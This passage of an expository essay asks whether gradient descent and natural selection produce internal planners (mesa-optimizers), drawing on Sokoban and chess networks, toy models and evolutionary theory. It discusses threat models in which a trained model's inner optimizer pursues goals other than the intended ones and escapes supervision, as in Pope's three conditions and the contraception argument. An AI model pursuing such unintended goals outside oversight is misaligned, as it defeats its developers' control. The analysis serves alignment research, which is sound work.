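horizon = 1 + 2^(k − 3) steps

The horizon grows this quickly because each layer can double the distance covered. If every point has a list of the points reachable within four steps, one more layer can combine these lists to find all points within eight steps.

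| Layers | Steps of look-ahead |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 129 |
| 15 | 4,097 |

The formula describes what a transformer could do with suitable weights, but gradient descent might never find them. Leela's network has 15 layers, yet Cruz found only faint traces of the seventh move. The comparison is loose, because a chess player faces an opponent and far more possible positions, but it suggests how far a trained network can fall short of what its depth might allow.

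Ma and Sojoudi's proof that training succeeds covers only the two-layer version, which doesn't have the extended look-ahead. The proof uses an idealized form of gradient descent that moves continuously instead of in steps. It also requires the training data to be worked examples of depth-first search that treat all the points alike, so that memorizing particular names doesn't help the transformer. Under these conditions, the transformer learns to search sets of points it has never seen. The proof therefore applies to a transformer that learns to search by imitating searches, but not to one that has to discover search from rewards alone, as the Sokoban network did.

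## What decides whether selection builds a planner

A varied world probably produces planners only when the right action also varies, in ways a simple rule can't capture. *E. coli* meets endlessly different patterns of chemicals, but one rule, to keep going while conditions improve, works tolerably well in nearly all of them. A Sokoban player also meets a new level every time, but no short rule will tell it which box to push first.

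The table compares the cases on this and on three other points that might explain why some of them plan.

| Case | How much the right action varies | What deciding on the spot costs | Memory | Useful halfway stages | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Not at all | It can't decide | None | None needed, since people designed it | Fixed object |
| Simple thermostat | On or off, by one rule | Very little | None | None needed, since people designed it | Controller without search |
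| *E. coli* | Little | A lot, since water soon knocks the cell off course | A few seconds | Probably swimming at random | Reflexes |
| Digger wasp | Somewhat | Time, while prey may slip away | Up to nine nests | Unknown | Routines guided by memory |
| *Portia* | A lot | Little, from a safe lookout | The route and the kind of prey | Unknown | Chooses routes in advance, perhaps without prediction |
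| Rat | A lot | Seconds at a junction | Long-lasting | Reflexes and habits | Probably plans |
| Human | Enormously | A large brain and a long childhood | Lifelong, plus writing | Reflexes, habits and simpler planning | Plans |
| Avida organism | Signals change meaning each generation | A longer program, so slower reproduction | Two numbers are enough | Backing away from mistakes | Usually reflexes, sometimes learning |
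| Sokoban network | A lot | A small loss of reward per step | Carried from move to move | Probably partial routes | Plans |
| Leela's chess network | A lot | A fixed number of layers | None between moves | Unknown | Looks ahead, but shallow rules can override it |

These cases suggest that selection is more likely to produce a planner when:

- the right action varies in ways that no simple rule captures
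- the system can predict the results of its actions well enough to choose between them
- comparing options costs less than acting badly
- the system can store intermediate results while it works
- a half-built ability to plan is already useful.

The ten cases differ in many ways at once, so they can't establish this list, and several of the entries are judgements. A mathematical model and some experiments that vary one condition at a time offer stronger support for parts of the list.

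### A model of the trade-off

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization effort in bits, as Yudkowsky does, so picking the best of 32 options takes five. Suppose a selection process has P bits to spend, and its product will face N situations that each need a completely different response. The process can spend everything on tuning fixed responses, which gives each situation P/N bits. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building a product that does x bits of searching for itself. The total for each situation is then

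(P − f(x))/N + x

The tuning has to cover all N situations, so the formula divides it by N. It doesn't divide x, because the product only has to solve the situation it currently faces.

One more bit of search adds 1 to the total but reduces the tuning by f′(x)/N, where f′(x) is the increase in f(x) from that extra bit. More search is therefore worth building as long as f′(x) is less than N. If f′(x) rises with x, the best x is where f′(x) = N, provided that f(x) doesn't exceed P and the product has enough computing power to do that much searching.

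Let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 10x². Then f′(x) is 20x, and the best x is N/20. With 100 situations, the best x is 5. Building the search uses 250 bits and leaves 750 for tuning, or 7.5 per situation. Search adds 5 more, so each situation gets 12.5 bits, compared with 10 without search.

But a search routine may do nothing useful until much of it is in place. Suppose it also requires 300 bits to start working. With 100 situations, search now gives 4.5 + 5 = 9.5 bits, which is worse than not searching.

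| Situations (N) | Best x if the product searches | Total without search | Total with search | Total with search and a start-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 100.25 | 70.25 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 20 | 21.25 | 15.25 |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| 120 | 6 | 8.3 | 11.3 | 8.8 |
| 150 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 10.4 | 8.4 |

Search gains N/40 bits per situation, minus a start-up penalty of 300/N. There is a net gain only when N² is more than 12,000, or N is above about 110. At that point the best amount of search jumps from none to about 5.5 bits. Without the penalty, it would increase gradually.

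The condition f′(x) = N doesn't depend on P. In this model, more varied training favours search, but a longer training run doesn't once there is enough effort to build search, because any extra effort goes into tuning.

### Where the model is too simple

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its most doubtful assumption is that every situation needs a completely different response. They admit that N is vague, because an environment can be divided into situations in more than one way. If 100 situations fall into ten groups, and the same response works throughout each group, N is really 10. Search then gives 70 bits, after subtracting the bits needed to set it up, while fixed responses give 100. For *E. coli*, N may be close to 1.

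They also assume that the resources needed to build search don't depend on N, since a search method is much the same wherever it is used. This is reasonable for Sokoban, where the rules never change between levels. It is less reasonable for an animal whose food, predators and terrain all behave differently, because its search would need a model of each.

The model leaves out the time and energy that planning uses. If a product finds the best option by trying them all, each extra bit doubles the work. If a fish with a predator close by has time for only 2 bits, then with the start-up overhead included, search is worthwhile only above 170 situations instead of 110.

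Finally, bits of tuning and bits of search may not add together. Tuning might find the same improvements as search, or it might make search better by suggesting good options to try. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far one can replace the other in Hex, where two players each try to connect their own sides of the board. The programs combined a trained network with a hand-written search. On a nine-by-nine board, ten times as much computing during training could replace about fifteen times as much during play.

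Jones had expected search during play to take much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily be exchanged for the other. Jones explains the difference between them by the fact that search during play has to deal with only one position, while training has to deal with all of them, which is also the explanation in the model.

The details of the Hex results fit the model less well. If P is proportional to the length of training, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest, making training ten times longer makes the tuning ten times as valuable. Each further tenfold increase should then replace ten times as much search as the one before, but in Hex each replaced about the same amount. Tuning seems to have diminishing returns, in which case selection should favor search more as training gets longer, contrary to what the model implies. The Hex results don't show how much training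 it takes to build search, because the networks were given a search procedure.

Chess is another test, because Hubinger and colleagues thought that a simple network trained to play it well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict how the chess engine Stockfish would score each move. Their program plays the move with the highest predicted score, without a separate search through later moves. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess.

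It was still weaker than programs that search. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 2299, while the version of Stockfish that supplied its training scores was rated 2711. Leela's policy network, which chooses moves directly, was rated 2292 alone and 2858 with search. So chess needs explicit search less than Hubinger and colleagues suggested, although search still helps a great deal.

Stockfish also did much of the searching in advance, spending the equivalent of 8,864 days scoring moves for the training. Ruoss and colleagues didn't establish what happens inside their network, which may look ahead as Leela's does.

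### Thresholds in experiments

Experiments have found sharp thresholds like the one in the model, but for learning and general problem-solving rather than planning. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) simulated gamblers choosing between two slot machines. One machine always pays nothing. The other has an average payout that is fixed for each gambler's life but varies between lives around a mean of −1, and single payouts vary around that fixed average. A gambler can try the second machine to find out how good it is, or always play the first.

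If the second machine's average payout has a standard deviation of 0.5 between lives, it is the better machine in only about 2 per cent of lives, so trying it is usually a waste. With a standard deviation of 2, it is better in 31 per cent. Even then, trying it may not be worthwhile if single payouts vary so much that the gambler would need most of a lifetime to learn anything useful from them. Lange and Sprekeler calculated the best strategy and found a sharp boundary where it changes from never exploring to exploring. Longer lives favoured exploring.

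They then used gradient descent to train recurrent networks as gamblers, and the networks' behavior largely matched the calculation. Near the boundary, on the side where exploring was slightly better, they trained 1,000 networks from different random starting points. Some explored, and others never played the second machine. The same training process can therefore produce different strategies by chance, and some networks get stuck with the worse one.

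*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of training tasks. Each task was a hidden formula that turned eight numbers into one, and a transformer had to predict the formula's output after seeing up to 16 examples. A transformer trained on few formulas treated every new formula as a mixture of those it knew, and predicted its output badly. One trained on many formulas could work out new ones from the examples. The change occurred between 16,384 and 32,768 training formulas.

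Above the threshold, remembering the old formulas would still have given a slightly better training score, so the score alone doesn't explain the switch. The experiment does support the claim that variety favours a general method over a set of stored answers. But working out a formula isn't the same as planning, since it can be done by direct calculation without comparing options.

### Short programs and fast programs

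A search routine can also describe complicated behaviour briefly. A memorized route through a maze with 1,000 two-way junctions takes 1,000 bits to store, while a general path-finding program might take only 600. A selection process that strongly favoured short descriptions might therefore produce the program even if every candidate were tested on the same maze. Hubinger and colleagues argue on these grounds that compression can favour an optimizer even when tasks vary little.

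Although a penalty on size favours the planner, a penalty on time favours the table of stored answers. To plan twelve hours ahead by trying every possible schedule, the planning thermostat would have to compare 4,096 of them every hour, while the table, though much longer, needs only one look-up.

Some evidence supports the effect of simplicity. Raventós and colleagues found that weight decay, which discourages large weights during training, considerably lowered the number of formulas needed for models to learn the general method. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a trade-off between accuracy and complexity predicted whether transformers would rely on remembered answers or use a general method in three kinds of task.

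A model can also lose a general method after learning it. When Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on a moderate variety of tasks, the models often learned the general method first and later switched to remembered answers. Greater variety delayed the switch more than proportionally. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) suggests that, in its own setting, the switch never happens above about 7,000 tasks. Below that threshold, halving the gap between the number of tasks and the threshold made memorizing take about four times as long.

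### The case against inner search

Ivan Vendrov disputes the argument from compression in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). Human programmers like short programs because they are easy to write and understand, and often don't mind slow ones. Gradient descent trains a network with a fixed size and a fixed number of steps. Vendrov imagines one with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Such a network gains nothing from a shorter description, and each option it evaluates uses computation that could have improved its first guess. Vendrov expects gradient descent to produce something more like a thermostat or a loose collection of rules of thumb.

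Vendrov allows for exceptions. In randomly generated mazes, for example, there may be no short cuts to learn, so a preference for simplicity could lead to search instead. The argument also doesn't rule out networks that represent goals and steer towards them without comparing options.

One reader asked why a network must use either pure search or none, since it could learn rules of thumb that make its search more efficient. Vendrov agreed that this is a matter of degree. Another reader argued that more settings of the weights produce simple behaviour than complicated behaviour, so training that starts from random weights is likely to find simple behaviour. Vendrov replied that gradient descent favours functions that are small in a mathematical sense, which is not the same as favouring functions with short descriptions.

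Much of the dispute is about the word "search". John Wentworth uses it for any general method that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a good plan. On this view, trying every option is only the crudest kind of search, and people mostly solve problems by breaking them into parts and using analogies. Vendrov, who would call a person who considers a few dozen possibilities "not very search-like", objected that Wentworth's definition would include methods that calculate the answer directly. *Searching for Search* (2022) concludes that people who worry about search inside networks don't have a clear idea of what it is.

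The Sokoban network is only weak evidence against Vendrov, because its varied levels resemble the random mazes. Chess provides stronger evidence. Vendrov expected that the part of AlphaZero that proposes moves wasn't searching, but was unsure because that part had learned to imitate a search. Researchers have since found look-ahead of only a few moves in Leela's network, which learned in a similar way. Vendrov seems to be right that a fixed budget keeps inner search small, but the budget doesn't prevent inner search entirely.

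The budget is also less fixed than it was in 2022. Many language models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they can take more steps on harder problems and refer back to what they have written.

### Memory, size and getting there step by step

Hubinger and colleagues expected memory to favour optimizers for a similar reason, since a system that can store partial results has more time to finish a search. The Sokoban network fits this expectation because it improves its plan over several moves. But Taufeeque and colleagues warn that networks of other designs might learn a different method, and Leela's network looks ahead in a single pass. Memory did not limit learning in Avida either.

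The effect of size is less clear. A larger network can represent more kinds of program, including optimizers, but it can also store more answers. Raventós and colleagues found that larger transformers needed more variety before they used the general method.

Whether a network memorizes or learns a general method can depend on which it learns faster, even when it has room to memorize everything. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) trained a small transformer to label items. It could remember each item's label or find the label in a list of examples that came with the question. With more than about 10,000 items, it learned to use the list, although it had enough room to memorize them all, because memorizing took longer with more items. With few items, it memorized the labels first, which removed the errors from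 which it would have learned to use the list. Nguyen and Reddy add that capacity may be the limit in networks of other designs.

A good design can lose to a worse one that is quicker to learn, which is a reason to doubt the model's assumption that selection simply picks the best x. Hubinger and colleagues recognize this problem and call it reachability. Gradient descent and natural selection both work by small steps, so they can reach a planner only if performance mostly improves along the way. A large part of a search routine might have to be in place before it helped at all.

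In Avida, learners evolved from organisms that already backed away from mistakes, but no learners evolved when the first turns were unpredictable. Useful halfway stages are easy to imagine for Sokoban. A network that marks only the next push is better than one that marks nothing, and each extra square of a route helps a little more. Nobody has yet traced the whole path that training took.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest two other influences. A system that learns to predict people may need to represent how they pursue goals, and could use the same mechanisms to pursue its own goals. A built-in search routine, on the other hand, may make it less useful for a system to learn its own. Leela's network learned to look ahead although it normally plays with a search program attached, but it is only a partial counterexample because it was trained to imitate a search.

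### A model of the world is not yet a search

A planner needs an internal model, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require one, because a system can respond to the world directly. *E. coli* more or less does this. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals must have an internal model.

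Their theorem concerns agents that receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it. A goal can have up to n steps, such as reaching one place and then another. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for every such goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If so, someone who knows only how the agent acts can work out the probability p that an action has a given result, with an error of at most

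√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a lever opens a door half the time, and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, the error is at most 24 percentage points. With 101 steps it is at most 7.5, and with 1,001 steps about 2.4.

The proof works by offering the agent choices between two goals. For example, we could ask a robot to press a lever ten times and let it choose between having the door open at most six times and having it open more than six times. Its choice shows which result is more likely. By changing the number and finding where the choice switches, we can estimate how often the lever works.

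The agent needs this knowledge only for goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action and still reveal nothing about these probabilities. The main theorem assumes the agent can see everything relevant and the world has a finite number of states and fixed rules. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to less general agents.

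The result makes variety of goals a factor, alongside variety of situations. *E. coli* can manage without a model partly because its goal is always the same, while a rat may have to find food in one place today and another tomorrow. Richens and colleagues suggest that simple navigation could have been enough to make animals evolve such models, if a failed first attempt was likely to kill them.

But as Richens and colleagues say, the theorem proves that the agent's behaviour contains a model, not that the agent uses one, so the agent may not be planning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for several things, and here it means only information about the results of actions. A thermostat that looks up its choices in a large enough table could meet the theorem's conditions. We could work out how fast the room cools by studying the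 table, although the thermostat never predicts a temperature.

Planners may still be more likely given the theorem, because an agent that needs the information anyway already has part of a planner. In the worked example, suppose that 200 of the 300 bits that search requires up front describe a model of the world that the product would need even without search. Search then requires only 100 additional bits up front, and it becomes the better option above about 63 situations instead of 110. This holds only if the information is in a form that a search could use, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

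## Where natural selection and gradient descent match and where they differ

Evidence about bacteria and rats bears on trained networks only if natural selection and gradient descent work alike in the ways that matter. The two are mathematically closer than they look, even though natural selection keeps random mutations that happen to help, while gradient descent calculates which way to change each weight.

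### Random mutations that add up to gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) that a simple process of mutation and selection follows gradient descent on average. In each round, every weight in a single network changes by a small random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the network's error falls or stays the same, the process keeps the changes. If the error rises by ΔU, it keeps them with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise restores the old weights. A larger β makes the process less likely to keep changes that raise the error.

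To see why this amounts to gradient descent, take a single weight and suppose that raising it increases the error, with slope g. A small change of ε then alters the error by about gε. The process keeps every downward change but rejects an upward change of size ε with a probability of about βgε. If it kept everything, upward and downward changes would cancel out, so the average movement comes entirely from the upward changes it rejects. Each would have moved the weight up by ε, so on average the rejections remove βgε × ε, or βgε². The average of ε² is σ², and only half the changes are upward, which gives

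average change in the weight = −(βσ²/2) × g

This is the gradient descent rule with a learning rate of βσ²/2. In a larger network, it holds for every weight at once.

We can check this on the one-weight network with input 2 and right answer 6. At a weight of 1, the error is 8 and the slope is −8. Let β be 1, and let each mutation be either +0.01 or −0.01. Raising the weight to 1.01 lowers the error to 7.92, so the process always keeps that change. Lowering it to 0.99 raises the error to 8.08, and the process keeps that change 92.3 per cent of the time. The weight therefore rises by an average of 0.000385 per mutation. The formula gives 0.0004, which differs slightly because the mutations are not infinitely small. Each mutation is about 25 times as large as the average movement, so the weight fluctuates a lot in any single run.

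If β is infinite, the process never accepts a higher error. The network moves downhill by an average of about 0.4σ per round, however steep the slope is. In a network with 1.3 million weights, the size of the Sokoban network, each mutation has a total length of about 1,140σ, so nearly all of the movement is perpendicular to the slope.

The proof requires only a single mutating network, not a population. Whitelam and colleagues note that more elaborate schemes, such as mutating a network's structure or letting a population of networks communicate, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

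### From a network to a species

A similar proof works for natural selection itself, but it requires six assumptions, and real evolution breaks all of them to some extent.

| Assumption | What happens in nature |
|---|---|
| Each genome has a fixed fitness | Fitness depends on the climate, rivals and predators |
| A genome is a fixed number of continuous quantities | DNA has four letters, and genomes change length |
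| Mutations are equally likely in every direction | Some mutations are much more common than others |
| Mutations are vanishingly small | One mutation can disable a gene |
| One parent has two offspring, and one of them continues the line | Many individuals reproduce at once |
| Individuals never mix their genes | Sexual species mix genes every generation, and bacteria can swap them |

The last two assumptions are unnecessary if genes eventually mix through the whole population and it doesn't split into separate species. Each small mutation then either spreads to everyone or dies out, and helpful ones are more likely to spread. If mutations tend to go in some directions more than others, selection follows a biased version of the slope.

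Even with these assumptions, "equivalent" is too strong a word, because the randomness in ordinary training comes from the choice of examples. Suppose every batch of examples pushes two weights up together or down together, but the pushes average out to zero. Gradient descent will move the two weights in step, while random mutation will move them independently because neither weight affects the average error. The proof is also less surprising than it sounds, because if mutations are tiny and equally likely in all directions, only the slope distinguishes one direction from another, and almost any method that selects for better scores will follow it.

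Defenders of the comparison answer that the many versions of gradient descent engineers use also differ in noise and step size. But engineers choose carefully between those versions because the differences affect the result. I think the proof supports a narrower conclusion, that both processes respond to small changes that improve performance. Neither can work toward a planner that would be useful only once complete.

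### Wider frameworks

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, fits natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning methods into one equation:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here Δθ is the change in whatever is being improved, and f is the slope of performance. M rescales the movement, b adds effects such as momentum, and ξ is noise.

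For natural selection, M is the variation in the population. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (Otwinowski and LaMont, 2019) explains that if traits follow a bell curve, selection changes their average at a rate equal to their variance times the slope of fitness. Suppose an extra centimetre of leg and an extra centimetre of ear would help wolves equally, but leg length has four times the variance and the two traits vary independently. Legs will then lengthen four times as fast. If all wolves had identical ears, selection could not change them until a mutation arose. Plain gradient descent needs no such variation and can change any weight that affects the error.

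Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that Frank's equation sorts methods into parts without establishing which of them evolution could carry out. Grimmer also criticizes Whitelam and colleagues for taking their acceptance rule from physics rather than population genetics. Grimmer's alternative is to follow small lineages within a large asexual population. Mutation adds variance in every generation. Some of it increases the variance within a lineage, and the rest moves the lineage's average at random. If mutation adds 1 unit of variance and the variance within the lineage grows by 0.3, the random movement must have a variance of about 0.7.

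With noise of this size, gradient descent faithfully simulates asexual evolution. Adam, a popular version of gradient descent, also needs a change to its momentum term. This result matches biology more closely than the earlier proof, but it doesn't cover wolves or people, because they reproduce sexually.

Whether gradient descent counts as selection depends on the definition. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, proposes one that doesn't require a population. Under this definition, a system's features must vary randomly, some states must last longer than others, and each state must tend to last about as long as the states just before it. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection are a special case. Arthur argues that gradient descent qualifies because the weights change quickly when the error is far from its minimum and slowly when it is close.

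Gradient descent does not vary the weights at random, since the slope directs each change. Arthur accepts this objection but thinks a broader definition of selection does little harm, because selective breeding also involves human control and still meets Lewontin's conditions. That is reasonable for a general theory of adaptation, but the difference between blind and directed changes still matters.

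Arthur's examples also help in thinking about reachability. A lock might have 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters. Someone who spun all the wheels once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to find a particular phrase, but only about ten minutes if each correct letter stayed in place. The faster search works only if a partly correct phrase is better than an entirely wrong one.

There may also be limits on the stages in between. Changing HEAD to TAIL one letter at a time takes four steps if any string of letters will do. It takes five if each stage must be a real word, as in HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. Similarly, organisms must survive at every stage on the way to becoming planners. A network doesn't die if it does badly, but gradient descent tends to undo changes that increase its error.

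### Two ways of training the same language model

Engineers can compare the two approaches directly with a method called an evolution strategy. It makes slightly altered copies of a network, scores each copy, and moves the original towards the alterations that scored well. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used it in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* to adjust billions of weights in language models with only 30 copies per round.

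They tested it on Countdown, a task in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. A model with 3 billion weights improved from 10 to 60.5 per cent correct. The best result with GRPO, a widely used gradient method that makes a model's better answers more likely, was 32.5 per cent.

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did not find the same advantage. GRPO did better in seven of their eight comparisons, usually by a few percentage points. They also found that a model trained with the evolution strategy got steadily worse at an older task, even after it had stopped improving at Countdown.

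*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared the methods on four tasks, using a model with 4 billion weights. The table gives the model's percentage of correct answers after training on each task separately.

| Task | Before training | Evolution strategy, 300 rounds | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 78.6 | 74.5 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 74.0 | 68.8 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 76.5 | 74.9 |
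| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7 | 88.1 | 86.6 |

The evolution strategy and GRPO reached similar scores but changed the weights differently. When Hoy and colleagues trained the model on the four tasks in turn, with 100 rounds each, the evolution strategy moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did. GRPO left about 88 per cent of the weights almost unchanged, compared with 2 to 4 per cent for the evolution strategy. The two methods also moved the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, yet networks with weights halfway between the two results still performed well.

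Their explanation is that most of the evolution strategy's movement is a random walk in directions that barely affect the task. For d weights, T rounds, N copies and a learning rate of α, the distance should be about

√(α²dT/N)

With 4 billion weights, 30 copies and their learning rate of 0.00075, this gives 86.6 after 100 rounds and 173.2 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. This is the same sideways movement as in Whitelam and colleagues' process, and averaging over the copies removes only part of it.

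Sideways movement can still affect other abilities. After all four tasks, the model's score on a test of general knowledge had fallen from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with the evolution strategy and risen to 78.3 with GRPO. Its score on a test of following instructions had risen 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fallen 1.3 with GRPO. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cautions that an experiment with one model, one training task and one test of older abilities can't easily distinguish general forgetting from overfitting to a small training set. Abdi and colleagues used this kind of experiment to test forgetting.

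Two processes can therefore produce quite different networks with equally good scores. But gradient descent had trained all these models before the comparison began, so the experiments don't show whether an evolution strategy would produce a planner from scratch. A better test would be to train a new network on Sokoban with an evolution strategy, then look for path channels like those gradient descent produced.

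### Genes and weights

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights directly, but natural selection can shape a brain only through genes. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries at most 2 bits, and the whole genome carries at most about 6.2 billion. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Even if every letter helped to build the brain, there would be only about one bit for every 16,000 connections. People who compare evolution with training sometimes call this limit an information funnel.

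The genome therefore can't list the strength of each connection. It has to supply rules for growing a brain, ways for the brain to learn, and drives to guide it. A language model with 4 billion 16-bit weights can hold 64 billion bits, about ten times as much as the genome.

The genome's limited size should make a planner more likely, for the same reason that compression can. An animal that can learn a map and plan routes on it doesn't need genes for each route. A large network has more room to memorize. But a tight limit on space is not enough to produce a planner. The genome of *E. coli* has only about 4.6 million letters, and the bacterium relies on a simple reflex.

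Genes may also be better than weights at producing large coordinated changes. A mutation that affects growth can enlarge a whole region of the brain, whereas one step of gradient descent changes each weight only slightly. Evolution might therefore sometimes get past a point where gradient descent would stop because no small change improves performance. But most large mutations are harmful, so it is hard to tell how much this helps.

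### Learning that dies with the learner

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) emphasizes that most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies. If a brain changes its connections twice a second for twenty years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates. Evolution then makes one small change to the mix of genes in the population, and the next generation starts learning again.

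Human culture lets some of this learning survive. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned passed to the next, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. On this account, people became much more capable in a short time because they began passing on learning that would otherwise have been lost, not because their brains suddenly improved.

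Pope is arguing against the idea that AI systems will make a similar leap when something inside them begins to improve much faster than training can improve them. Gradient descent doesn't discard what a network has learned after each step, so it has no comparable waste to recover. To repeat what happened to humans, Pope argues, a developer would have to:

- build an inner learner whose own measure of success left out human values
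- give it about a billion times as much optimization as the outer process
- let it run without supervision.

Pope accepts that AI could still advance suddenly for other reasons, for instance if AI systems contributed to AI research.

This argument is strong on the speed of progress but weaker on planners. The inner optimizer Pope has in mind is a learning process that keeps changing a brain's connections, whereas a mesa-optimizer only has to search. The Sokoban network, for example, builds and compares routes as it plays, even though its weights stay fixed.

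The loss of learning at death does strengthen selection for the ability to learn. Genes can't record where this year's food is, so each animal has to find out for itself. Once it has a map, planning with it is a further advantage. Gradient descent can store facts about the training data in the weights, so the network has less to work out later, but it can't store the answer to a level or question that wasn't in that data.

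### Feedback from a lifetime or an example

Natural selection gets very little information from each life because it responds to how many offspring an organism leaves, without identifying which of the organism's decisions helped. In the wolf example, the share of the helpful variant rose by less than one percentage point in a generation of 1,000 animals. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates how each weight affected the error on each batch of examples.

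Such precise feedback makes it easier to correct individual mistakes with shallow rules, such as the Leela network's preference for safe positions. It also makes it easier to build a mechanism from many small parts, as in the Sokoban network, whose routes began to compete within the first 1 per cent of training. I don't think precision alone favours either reflexes or planners.

The length of time that the feedback covers probably matters more. Fitness depends on an animal's whole life, so selection can favour a jay that hides food and benefits months later. Reinforcement learning can also reward results that come after many moves. Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text, and each prediction is scored immediately. Planning can still help them predict, because people often write a sentence with its ending in mind, but the pressure to plan is less direct.

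### A target that moves

For many traits, the best design depends on what the rest of the population is doing. Suppose a population has 20 males and 80 females, and they produce 200 young. Each male has 10 offspring on average and each female 2.5, so parents who have sons get more grandchildren. This advantage disappears as sons become more common, so selection pushes the population towards equal numbers of males and females.

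Predators and prey change each other's fitness in a similar way. If a predator learns or evolves to expect one escape route, prey that always use it will be caught more often. A planner can respond to the new danger at once, while an inherited reflex may take generations to change. Such changes should therefore make planners more likely, as long as planners can anticipate them.

Ordinary training uses a fixed set of examples and a fixed measure of error, so it lacks the pressure that comes from opponents that keep improving. Self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, restores this pressure because each improvement creates a harder opponent. This difference is therefore as much between training methods as between biology and computing.

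### A designer who chooses the lessons

Programmers choose a network's training data and measure of success, whereas nobody chose the environments in which animals evolved. Programmers can make planning more useful by setting varied puzzles with long-delayed rewards. They can also supply examples of a planner's choices, as Leela's developers did, or set only tasks that a simple rule can solve.

If a network develops an unwanted habit, programmers can add new examples and train it again, whereas in natural selection no one changes the environment to fix a problem. Programmers therefore have more influence over whether a planner appears, although they may get one without intending to. Guez and colleagues did not give their network a planning routine, but they chose a game that rewards planning.

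Some people prefer to compare training with selective breeding, mainly because AI developers, like breeders, choose which behaviour to reward. Dog breeders decided which dogs would breed, partly by how well the dogs behaved around people, and many modern breeds rarely attack anyone unprompted. Gradient descent gives developers finer control than breeders have, because breeders must wait for useful variation and can act on a dog's brain only through its genes.

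Selective breeding is closer to training than natural selection is in one respect, which is that a person chooses the target. But the result may not work as the breeder expects. Selecting bacteria for staying put mostly produced mutants that couldn't swim. The fruit fly experiments avoided this kind of shortcut by changing which fruit was bitter from one generation to the next. Someone who wanted to breed or train a planner would need to block the easier solutions in the same way.

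### Training as a lifetime of learning

Pope had argued in an earlier post, *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, that learning within a human life is a better guide to AI than evolution. A brain adjusts its connections in response to rewards and prediction errors, and a network adjusts its weights, often in response to similar signals. In this comparison, the brain's reward system corresponds to the training measure, and the learning produces a person's values.

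Comparing training to a child's learning seems right about the mechanism, since a weight is much more like a connection in the brain than like a gene. The comparison works less well for who chooses the rewards. A child is born with a reward system that nobody designed, while developers can change a network's rewards whenever they like. In that respect, training is closer to selective breeding.

Pope uses the comparison to cast doubt on pessimistic predictions about AI. But it also makes humans more relevant to the puzzle about planners. If training resembles a lifetime of learning, people are examples of network-like learners that end up planning. We don't know how much of that ability each person learns. Evolution supplied the hippocampus and the rest of the brain's layout, so a human brain starts with far more useful structure than a network with random weights.

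Some recent training may have brought back the two levels that Pope thought were missing. Developers now reward language models for reaching correct answers after long written reasoning. Gradient descent is the outer process and the reasoning is the inner one, in which the model can try an idea, find a mistake and start again before the next gradient update. Very long reasoning on hard problems might therefore come close to meeting Pope's three conditions.

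One good reply is that training can respond to the reasoning itself as well as to the final answer, whereas evolution can't copy an animal's experiences into its genes. Another is that the model keeps what earlier training taught it, including a good deal about human values. A 30,000-step chain of reasoning is also 40,000 times shorter than the 1.2 billion updates in Pope's estimate, and the weights don't change while the model writes it.

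Long reasoning is therefore a poor match for a human lifetime, but it does let a model search by writing down several options, working out where each leads and choosing one. It probably increases the likelihood of planning more than any other difference between current training and the training that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind in 2019.

### The argument about contraception

Much of the dispute over comparing evolution with training concerns the goals planners acquire. It centres on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that training can't reliably instil the intended goals, since evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who use contraception.

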